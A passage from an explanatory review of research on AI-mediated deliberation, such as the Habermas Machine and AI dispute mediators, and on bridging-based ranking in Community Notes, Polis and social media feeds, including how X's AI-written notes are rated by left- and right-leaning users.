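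On balance, people's opinions moved toward the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%. So dissenters could have more than a proportional say in the wording and still be more likely to adopt the majority's view than majority members were to adopt theirs. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved because they had seen more statements leaning toward the majority.

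### A test on a cross-section of the UK

Most of these participants came from an online research platform. For a more representative sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, to find 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They took part in three weekly one-hour sessions in the spring of 2023, and all groups discussed the same nine questions. Participants again endorsed the statements, and their groups again became less divided.

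Because everyone discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Support also rose for reducing the prison population, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

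Agreement within small groups does not necessarily mean agreement across a country. On asylum, five-person groups could each become more united while the whole sample moved to a nearly even split.

It's also a little worrying that separate groups moved the same way after reading statements from the same AI. The researchers tested whether groups moved toward the positions the AI's statements favored, and found no significant relationship. But this test covers only which side a statement favored, so it could miss a bias in which reasons the AI included.

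### What its designers think it can add

Several members of the team set out the system's strengths and limits in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They start with the political scientist James Fishkin's observation that it is hard to give everyone an equal say, include as many people as possible and have them think carefully, all at the same time. A national vote does the first two, while a citizens' assembly lets people think carefully but includes only a few of them.

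An AI mediator could help because it can read far more than a person. No human could combine a thousand written opinions into one statement. The 2026 paper suggests dividing a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, merging these into one statement for each cluster of ten tables, and finally merging the cluster statements into one. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage. This is still a proposal, as the experiments used groups of no more than five. The paper warns that in very large groups, aiming for approval might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

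The designers also think equal treatment is easier to build into an AI mediator than into a person, because the voting rule is explicit and a community could change it, for example to give minorities more weight. But equal votes don't ensure equal treatment if the model predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Its predictions could be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to express their views. The paper suggests showing members their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

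The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If Ruth and Carl both think a third of the population is foreign-born, it may write a statement that assumes this, and both may sign it. The 2026 paper suggests that an AI could first help each person learn about the topic and test their assumptions, much as in a debunking dialogue. This would combine the two kinds of intermediary, but it would give one system influence over both what people believe and what they sign. The paper acknowledges the danger of leading participants to a predetermined conclusion.

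Members who never meet also have little chance to build trust or empathy, which they may need to carry out their agreement. The system assumes that people write what they really think, but with a real decision at stake, Carl might exaggerate his position to pull the statement toward it. The designers don't yet know how much this would distort the results, or whether people would take part in good faith.

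### Sending an AI to deliberate for you

Writing opinions and critiques takes time, so some researchers have tried having AI do that too. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI representative that interviews them, keeps notes on their views, joins deliberations on its own, and writes and ranks statements. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. It had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 representatives when Low and colleagues analyzed it.

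The representatives tended to sound alike. The researchers scored how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that representatives wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about a user didn't make an opinion more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the AI was partly filling in its own views where it didn't know the user's.

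Users could correct their representatives at any time, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted by the site, only 8 ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied with theirs. Still, a statement that wins among AI representatives is weaker evidence of agreement than one that people have read and ranked themselves. It also can't create mutual knowledge if nobody reads it.

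### Mediating a heated dispute

The Habermas Machine's participants had differing opinions but were not in a dispute with each other. Hale and Gratch (2026) studied angrier conflicts in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. Participants played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer who believed he had received the wrong basketball jersey. Each side had posted a bad review of the other, and they had to negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies. GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had another participant as mediator, with no mediation experience required, and some had no mediator.

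| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.53). With samples this small, the AI's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 percentage points lower than a human mediator's to 8 points higher.

The effect on emotion was clearer. Hale and Gratch had a language model score the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It did not fall significantly with a human mediator or, when there was no mediator, at the points where the AI would have stepped in. The language model's scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

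The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it suggested exchanging a refund for the return of the jersey, with both sides updating their reviews. Suggesting trade-offs is a different skill from finding wording that everyone likes, and probably more useful when two sides want different things. But only one side of each dispute was human, and the human mediators were novices, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could calm two angry people or replace a professional.

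### Did they agree, or was the wording vague?

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that approval alone can't show that an AI has found a real compromise, because its statements may be "simply vague enough to obscure disagreement". They also suspect that people in these experiments accept statements easily because little is at stake and the setting encourages compromise. In a real political fight, people would soon sort the statements by which side they seemed to help.

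The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a system for teaching people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality. Habermolt provides some evidence for the objection. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best matched users' views, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. An AI instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how well its statements matched users' views. When comparing them with ordinary AI summaries, one judge rated the specific statement the better match in 26% of cases, and the other did so in 87%. So there may be a trade-off between being specific and being representative, but its size is very uncertain.

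The best reply comes from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether vague statements win more support. The study measures ambiguity by asking people how a statement applies to particular cases, rather than whether it sounds vague. For example, suppose the statement is "The government should decide every asylum claim within a year", and an official rejects an incomplete claim after eleven months without a hearing. People are asked whether the statement permits this. If *p* is the share who say it does, the ambiguity score for this case is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 0.64 if they split eight to two, and 1 if they split evenly. The statement's overall score is the average across many cases.

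Contrary to Dong and colleagues' expectations, more ambiguous statements did not get more support across opposing groups in four public consultations on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements. The researchers also scored the ambiguity of statements from the Habermas Machine, keeping only groups that had started with at least one supporter and one opponent. As ambiguity rose, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vague wording seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

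This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it has limits. Language models stood in for the people judging the cases, and in a check on 20 university speech policies, their scores correlated at only 0.48 with real people's scores. The scores are also relative, so they can show that the Habermas Machine's vaguer statements did no better than its clearer ones, but not whether its statements were vague overall. And the study observed existing statements, so something else about the ambiguous ones may have put people off.

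Even when a statement is precise, Ruth can't tell from the vote why Carl accepted it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws a similar point from several critics of the Habermas Machine, who think people must also be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them. The machine's designers reply in their 2026 paper that common ground requires only that people accept something for present purposes, as in Stalnaker's account. A useful statement could even include what the group still disagrees about. This view is reasonable if the statement is an agenda for further talks, but less so if an official has to carry it out.

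Dong and colleagues' method suggests an easy improvement. Before the final vote, the AI could ask Ruth and Carl how the statement applies to a few hard cases and show each the other's answers. They would then know whether they were agreeing to the same thing.

### Hostile groups and lasting effects

No controlled study appears to have tested whether an AI-written joint statement can unite hostile partisan groups. The Habermas Machine study's representative sample matched the UK population on demographics, but not on party or hostility toward opponents. Nobody changed their view on Brexit, perhaps the most entrenched issue the study covered.

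Studies of hostility between American partisans have mostly tested conversations with an AI rather than statements written by one, with mixed results. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, chatbots that defied partisan expectations reduced affective polarization more reliably among Democrats than among Republicans. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found no overall benefit from discussing a political issue with an AI compared with doing a task without AI.

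The closest test of a joint statement between hostile groups took place during a war, between April and July 2024, with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Each group first held its own online dialogue, and about 120 people then joined a shared one. Participants wrote statements and voted on them, an algorithm picked those with support in every group, and a language model condensed these into clearer wording. Representatives of each side reviewed the text before everyone voted on it.

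At least 84% of each group agreed with every final statement, and at least 90% agreed with each of five demands to world leaders. The top-ranked demand, for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, is specific, but another, for recognition of both sides' trauma, is more open to interpretation.

However, all the participants were already working for peace, and there was no comparison group. People also resolved one of the hardest issues by talking to each other between dialogues. The Israeli Jewish participants had said they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of October 7, 2023, and some people worried that this would rule out any discussion of why it happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant describing its causes. This distinction made the later discussions easier.

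We don't know whether this kind of agreement lasts. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after each session, and the final vote in Konya and colleagues' study recorded agreement only at that moment. Participants in the debunking experiments were questioned again after two months. A study of joint statements could do the same, asking people whether they still accept the text and what they now think it means.

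## How does bridging-based ranking find agreement, and does it work?

Bridging-based ranking finds agreement by looking for content approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system on X in which users propose and rate notes correcting posts. A note appears only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Evidence suggests that the notes that appear are mostly accurate and that they slow the spread of misleading posts. But most proposed notes never appear, and accurate notes on divisive topics are especially likely to stay hidden. When researchers applied bridging and similar methods to whole social media feeds, hostility between Republicans and Democrats fell only slightly.

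The idea has spread beyond X. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company now runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead of relying on outside fact-checkers.

### Engagement, majorities and bridging

Most social media feeds rank posts by engagement. The platform predicts which posts a user will click on, watch or reply to, and shows those first. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that sensational posts and posts hostile to the other side get more engagement, so an algorithm can promote them without being designed for any political purpose. In a controlled experiment described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), the combination of personalizing rankings and rewarding engagement made audiences more polarized and led them to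 more extreme content.

A platform could instead count votes. An early version of Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. But the result of a count depends on who votes. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) explain in their research review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, that raters also tended to call a note unhelpful if its author supported the other party.

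Suppose 1,000 people, 700 left-leaning and 300 right-leaning, rate two notes under a post about immigration. Note A is liked by 90% of the left and 10% of the right, or 660 people. Note B is liked by 65% of each side, or 650 people. Ranking by total approval would put A first, 66% to 65%, although nearly everyone on the right dislikes it.

On polarizing topics, the designers of Community Notes wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful. Keith Coleman gives COVID-19 as an example of such a topic in *The Making of Community Notes*, Asterisk's interview with the team.

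### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter's own staff, set out the scoring model. X has changed many details since, but the central idea is the same. The model records a "helpful" rating as 1 and an "unhelpful" rating as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

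- The overall mean is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept is how generous this particular rater is.
- The two factors place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of the scale and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model has accounted for everything else. This is the note's score.

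The model adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the actual ratings as well as possible, without using labels for who is on the left or the right. People who usually rate the same notes the same way end up with similar factors. In a politically divided crowd, the resulting scale will probably be close to a left-right one.

To score notes A and B, suppose the model gives everyone on the left a factor of −1 and everyone on the right a factor of +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the overall mean and the rater intercepts be zero. For note A, the model then has to satisfy two equations:

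- Left: note intercept − note factor = 0.90
- Right: note intercept + note factor = 0.10

For note A, the solution is an intercept of 0.50 and a factor of −0.40. For note B, both equations equal 0.65, so the intercept is 0.65 and the factor is zero. Viewpoint explains much of A's approval but none of B's, so B now ranks higher.

The 700 to 300 split no longer affects the score. Another thousand left-leaning raters with the same opinions would raise A's share of the vote but not its bridging score. In this simplified version, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so high approval on one side can still make up for low approval on the other. A note approved by all of the left and 30% of the right would tie with B.

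Real ratings are much sparser, with an average of about ten per note in the early data. Suppose only left-leaning users have rated a note so far, and 90% of them like it. The note might be good, or it might just appeal to the left. An intercept of 0.90 with a factor of zero fits these ratings just as well as an intercept of zero with a factor of −0.90.

Wojcik and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty for large numbers, five times heavier for intercepts than for factors. The model therefore explains approval by viewpoint wherever it can. In this case, the solution with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.15 and a factor of about −0.75, so the note scores low until people on the other side also approve of it. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings, because they provide little evidence to outweigh it.

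In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear under a post. The system labeled notes at −0.08 or below "not helpful" and those in between "needs more ratings". (The scores of A and B aren't comparable with these thresholds, because the example left out the overall mean and the penalty.) The designers set a high bar because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. A note also needed at least five ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system, reports that the effective minimum was about ten by 2026.

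After a first round of scoring, the 2022 system dropped raters who had matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts or had written too many unhelpful notes. This removed roughly half of the raters, and the model then scored the notes again. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it also rewards people for predicting the consensus. Someone who correctly objected to notes that both sides wrongly liked could be dropped.

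### Polis and the problem of fixed groups

Polis, a consultation platform on which people vote on each other's short statements, sorts participants into groups. According to *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, it fills in missing votes with estimates, places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into clusters. It then multiplies each statement's approval rates in the different clusters. The product, called group-informed or group-aware consensus, is small if few people in any one cluster approve of the statement.

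Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group. Its organizers usually choose the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. The table applies each rule to the two notes.

| Rule | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority count | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Community Notes (no penalty) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Polis | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Remesh | 0.10 | 0.65 |

When the groups differ in size, multiplying their approval rates can oddly favor a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support. Blair and colleagues give the example of a statement that 60% of all participants approve, where one group makes up 70% of the participants and the other 30%. If 60% of each group approve, the Polis score is 0.36. If everyone in the small group but only three-sevenths of the large group approve, the score rises to 0.43.

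Their main criticism is that Polis and Remesh each divide people in one way, but people disagree along more than one line. Suppose Ruth and Carl's town considers a cap on rent increases. Half of the left and half of the right are renters, and the rest are homeowners. On each side, all the renters and 20% of the homeowners like the cap, so approval is 60% on both the left and the right. That looks like common ground, but comparing renters with homeowners would have shown that 80% of homeowners rejected the proposal.

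Blair and colleagues' remedy is to let every other statement define a division. To score the rent cap, the system would:

1. take another statement, such as "The town needs more parking";
2. divide the participants into those who approve of that statement and those who don't;
3. score the rent cap across these two groups;
4. repeat this for every other statement and average the scores.

They prove that any scoring rule must have this form if it treats all voters alike, gives the same score when every voter is duplicated, and combines two sets of statements by a weighted average.

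One version, called pairwise disagreement, is easy to interpret. For every pair of people who approve of a statement, it measures how often the two disagree about other statements. If Ruth and Carl both approve of the rent cap but vote differently on almost everything else, they add a lot to its score, while Ruth and a friend who always votes as she does add nothing. In tests with votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, the new measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own method.

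But the remedy counts every statement equally, so someone could submit twenty statements about parking and make parking look like the town's main division.

Community Notes places people on a single scale of viewpoints instead of sorting them into camps, but a single scale can also miss divisions. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second dimension, the model's prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. One scale was therefore probably enough for the American pilot, though it may not have been enough for the more than 60 countries that Community Notes has since reached.

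Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects to calling any of this consensus. Polis users can't reply to each other and can only vote on isolated statements of up to 140 characters. Connor argues that this turns consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that software finds in their votes. Adding language models, in Connor's view, would produce "illusions of consensus", generic statements that look like agreement but no longer reflect what people were arguing about. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that it dropped Polis after one trial because the statements Polis identified as consensus had no real connection with each other.

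Polis doesn't currently use language models, though its developers have experimented with Claude. Connor's evidence comes mostly from the developers' public statements, consultation data and media coverage, not from asking participants whether they accept the results. The charge fits an AI-written summary that nobody votes on better than a single statement that most people in every group have approved, which is a real but narrow agreement. But Connor is right that voting can't settle everything. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders settled one of their hardest disputes by talking between votes.

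### Are the notes accurate, and do both sides trust them?

Miller and colleagues cite the most direct evidence on accuracy, a study by Allen and colleagues that examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found that 97% were entirely accurate. This is impressive for volunteers, but vaccines have a large published literature that anyone can look up. Accuracy may be lower for notes about a war or a shooting, where good sources are scarce in the first few days.

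Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change what people believe by showing Twitter users misleading posts, with or without a note, and asking whether they agreed with the posts' main claims. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 users, people who saw a note chosen by a bridging model were 41% less likely to agree than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule.

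The researchers used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so its result probably overstates how well the chosen algorithm works. In a new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, the algorithm's notes made people 26% less likely to agree with the posts they were attached to. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers didn't test the 84% rule again in this second survey, so it's unclear how much of bridging's advantage in correcting beliefs would have remained.

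The notes had no significant effect on whether people called the post "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. Similarly, when researchers told people the correct number of immigrants, their views on immigration hardly changed.

Compared with simpler selection rules, bridging raised the share of people who found the notes helpful by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. A gap remained, with nearly 80% of Democrats finding the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

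People may trust the notes because ordinary users write them or because they give reasons. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tested both possibilities by showing 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. Some saw bare warnings that a post was misleading, from either experts or the community, and others saw notes that explained why. People on the left and right trusted the notes more than the bare warnings, mainly because of the explanation and not because they trusted the community more than experts. This fits the debunking experiments, in which calling the AI an expert made little difference.

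Trust could still suffer if most notes are attached to one side's posts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that posts by Republicans are more likely than posts by Democrats to receive notes.

### Do the notes slow misleading posts?

Once notes appear, they reduce likes and reposts. In an experiment on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues randomly chose which users could see notes during their normal use of the site. Users who could see them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts with notes.

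Later studies looked at how whole posts spread. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 237,677 posts with more than 431 million reposts. It estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62.0% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted their own misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note was attached. These studies did not randomly assign notes to posts, so their estimates depend on how well the researchers predicted what would have happened without a note.

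But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that when X expanded Community Notes to more users, engagement with misleading posts fell no faster than engagement with other fact-checked posts, which also declined. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) notes that the same researchers have reported both a large effect and no effect.

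Delay can explain most of this apparent contradiction. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that notes take 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that halves the remaining reposts prevents only about a tenth of the total. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. By this rough calculation, notes would reduce reposts by between 1% and 2% across all posts with a proposed note, which would be very hard to detect in platform-wide data.

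Notes may also make conversations angrier. Another study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that after a note appeared, anger in the replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%, with larger effects on political posts. Some of this anger may be directed at the person who posted the falsehood, but a system that brings people's factual beliefs closer together could still make them like each other less.

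### Why most notes never appear

From January 2021 to January 2025, contributors wrote 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 8.3% of the notes reached "helpful" status, after an average of 26 hours, while 87.7% remained at "needs more ratings". Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his mugshot with the words "Election Interference, Never Surrender!" received the most notes, 90, but none had appeared by the time of the study.

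In that case, showing no note may have been reasonable, because the post expressed a political opinion more than a checkable claim. It's harder to defend in other cases. One report that Mohammadi and colleagues cite found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. Another study found that the more polarizing the topic, the less likely accurate notes are to reach "helpful" status. This follows from the design, because a system that requires approval from both sides will show no note when they disagree about the facts, even if one side is right.

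More raters would not solve the problem. Miller and colleagues looked at human-written notes in June 2026 that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict. Of these, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful, so about four in five had no verdict despite having enough ratings.

X has tried to reduce the delay. After criticism that notes appeared too slowly, it announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. AI-written notes have also increased the supply, but users' ratings still decide which notes appear.

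Faster scoring won't help if one side deliberately blocks notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note became visible about three hours after the post. The account behind the post then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals from this channel and one other.

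Bridging makes these campaigns more effective when the people behind them belong to the smaller side. In the example with 1,000 raters, each side accounts for half of a note's score, so each of the 300 people on the right has more than twice the influence of each of the 700 on the left. If a campaign cut the right's approval of note B from 65% to 15%, B's share of the vote would fall from 65% to 50%, but its bridging score would fall from 0.65 to 0.40. This weighting protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also lets the minority block notes it doesn't like. The rater filter offers some protection, but simulations that Mohammadi and colleagues cite suggest that even a small share of bad raters can keep helpful notes from appearing.

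### Re-ranking whole feeds

A platform could apply similar ideas to everything people see, not just corrections. This would target affective polarization more than factual beliefs. In earlier experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tried showing people posts in chronological order, removing reshared posts, and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

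*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) had more success by targeting hostile content directly. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ordered people's feeds on X in real time, without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

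In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed a ten-day experiment in which the feeds changed only in the last seven days. Among people whose feeds pushed hostile posts down, warmth toward the other party rose by 2.1 degrees on the 100-degree feeling thermometer, compared with people whose feeds stayed the same. Among people who saw more hostile posts, it fell by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in these feelings in the United States. Both estimates are uncertain, and each effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees.

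Three-quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though not in the survey after the experiment.

This study tested only removing hostility, while Stray and colleagues also tested finding agreement. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, participants became a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own, which narrowed the gap in warmth between the two by about 1.5 degrees.

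The table shows the five alternatives and their effects on a broader index of affective polarization.

| Change to the feed | Significant fall in polarization? |
|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | No |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic posts down | Yes (0.042 standard deviations) |
| Add posts that defy political stereotypes | No |
| Replace political posts with ones that an AI expects both parties to value | No |
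| Add news from credible and politically varied sources | Yes (0.044 standard deviations) |

The fourth alternative is the closest to bridging-based ranking as Community Notes practices it, and on its own it had no clear effect. Bridging may still work, since all five estimates pointed toward less polarization and the differences between them may be due to chance. The experiment also relied on an AI's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like, whereas Community Notes uses their actual ratings. But the experiment gives no reason to think that predicted approval from both parties reduces hostility more than plain news or less abuse does.

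The pooled effect is also small, at 0.027 standard deviations. This was one of ten main outcomes, three of which changed significantly, so the effect could be due to chance, though Piccardi and colleagues' similar result makes that less likely. Stray and colleagues found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people who saw more of it, and none on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

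Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that defied stereotypes. They spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and about 20 more on X, so a platform might not lose much by making such changes.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write less divisive posts if those posts reached more people. This is plausible, but no experiment on individual users can test it.

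### When approval from both sides is evidence of truth

Community Notes users rate whether a note is helpful, and the system treats agreement between opposing sides as a sign that it is. Whether their agreement is also a sign that the note is true depends on how the two sides' mistakes are related.

Suppose 100 notes are proposed, 50 accurate and 50 false. Each side approves 40 of the accurate notes and 10 of the false ones. If the system displayed every note that one side approved, 80% of them would be accurate. The table shows what happens if it displays only notes that both sides approve.

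| How the sides' mistakes are related | Accurate notes displayed | False notes displayed | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approve different false notes | 32 | 0 | 100% |
| Their mistakes are unrelated | 32 | 2 | 94% |
| They make the same mistakes | 40 | 10 | 80% |

In the last case, the second side's approval adds nothing.

Partisan mistakes are usually of the first kind. Ruth may approve a false note that makes the left look good, but Carl will probably object to it. Bridging is well suited to catching these mistakes, and the 97% figure suggests that few other mistakes got into the notes about COVID-19.

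Bridging-based ranking can't catch a mistake that both sides make. If raters on the left and the right believe the same false note, viewpoint doesn't explain their approval, so the model gives the note a high score. Raters can protect against this by checking the claim in different places, but not if they all ask the same chatbot. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 79.6% of English-language notes include a link, but that the most common destinations are X itself, Wikipedia and YouTube.

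## What happens when an AI writes the fact-checks and both sides vote?

When an AI writes Community Notes and people vote on them, raters on the left and the right like its notes somewhat more than human ones, and more posts get a note. X has worked this way since September 2025. It is the closest existing example of a shared intermediary with a human check, because the AI only proposes notes and people who usually disagree decide which ones appear. But by June 2026 one AI system was writing more than half of the notes that appeared, and there seems to be no independent audit of their accuracy.

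### How an AI gets to write notes

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number who isn't already a contributor can connect an AI to Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work for X's owner, SpaceXAI, describe three tests that a new AI writer must pass on its latest 50 notes:

1. At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
2. A classifier must find at least 98% of them free of harassment and abuse.
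3. A model trained on raters' past judgments scores each note. At least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of notes that raters found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these tests checks whether a note is true, so raters have to judge that. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

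The number of notes an AI may submit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If eight of the last ten verdicts on a writer's notes were "not helpful", the limit drops to two a day. An AI with the average human writer's hit rate of 1.4% could submit about five notes a day, so an AI needs a much higher hit rate than that to operate at scale.

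AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have requested a note on or asked Grok to verify. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day and the longest about 24,000, and only writers with a good record can use the longer ones. Raters see a label saying that an AI wrote the note, but the bridging formula scores these notes like any others.

### Do both sides prefer the AI's notes?

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran it on X for three months from November 2025. For each post, Grok searched for evidence, with instructions to include left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. An OpenAI model then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts, and 42,521 users rated the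 two sets of notes 108,169 times.

The table shows the average share of ratings that were "helpful", with raters grouped by their place on X's viewpoint scale.

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

On posts with both kinds of note, the AI's lead was slightly smaller, at about 9 points among raters on the left, 11 among neutral raters and 5 among raters on the right.

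The lead also shrank among raters with more extreme views. Li and Bakker fitted an equation for the AI's advantage on a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

Here *v* is the rater's viewpoint, negative for the left and positive for the right. The predicted advantage of the AI's notes is about 0.10 both at the center and at −0.5, but only 0.01 at +0.5, and beyond about +0.55 raters are predicted to prefer human notes. Such a simple curve may fit poorly at the extremes, but the raw percentages show the same lopsided pattern. Human notes did about equally well with the left and the right. The AI's notes got higher approval than human notes from both sides, but did 6 points better with the left than with the right.

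It's not clear why. Right-leaning raters may have reacted to the AI label or to the sources. The AI linked to Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and to the BBC in 4.2%, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for human writers. People linked most often to posts on X.

Raters can also tick reasons for their verdicts. In favorable ratings, they credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes on the same posts (58.2% against 51.2%). In critical ratings, they were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%) but more likely to call them unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They marked the two kinds of note "incorrect" about equally often, so the AI's advantage seems to come from its tone and sourcing rather than greater accuracy.

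### Why fewer of the AI's notes appeared

Despite the better ratings, only 13.07% of the AI's notes appeared under posts, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged the post. Where a post had both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the scoring model holds back notes with few ratings. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for the AI's.

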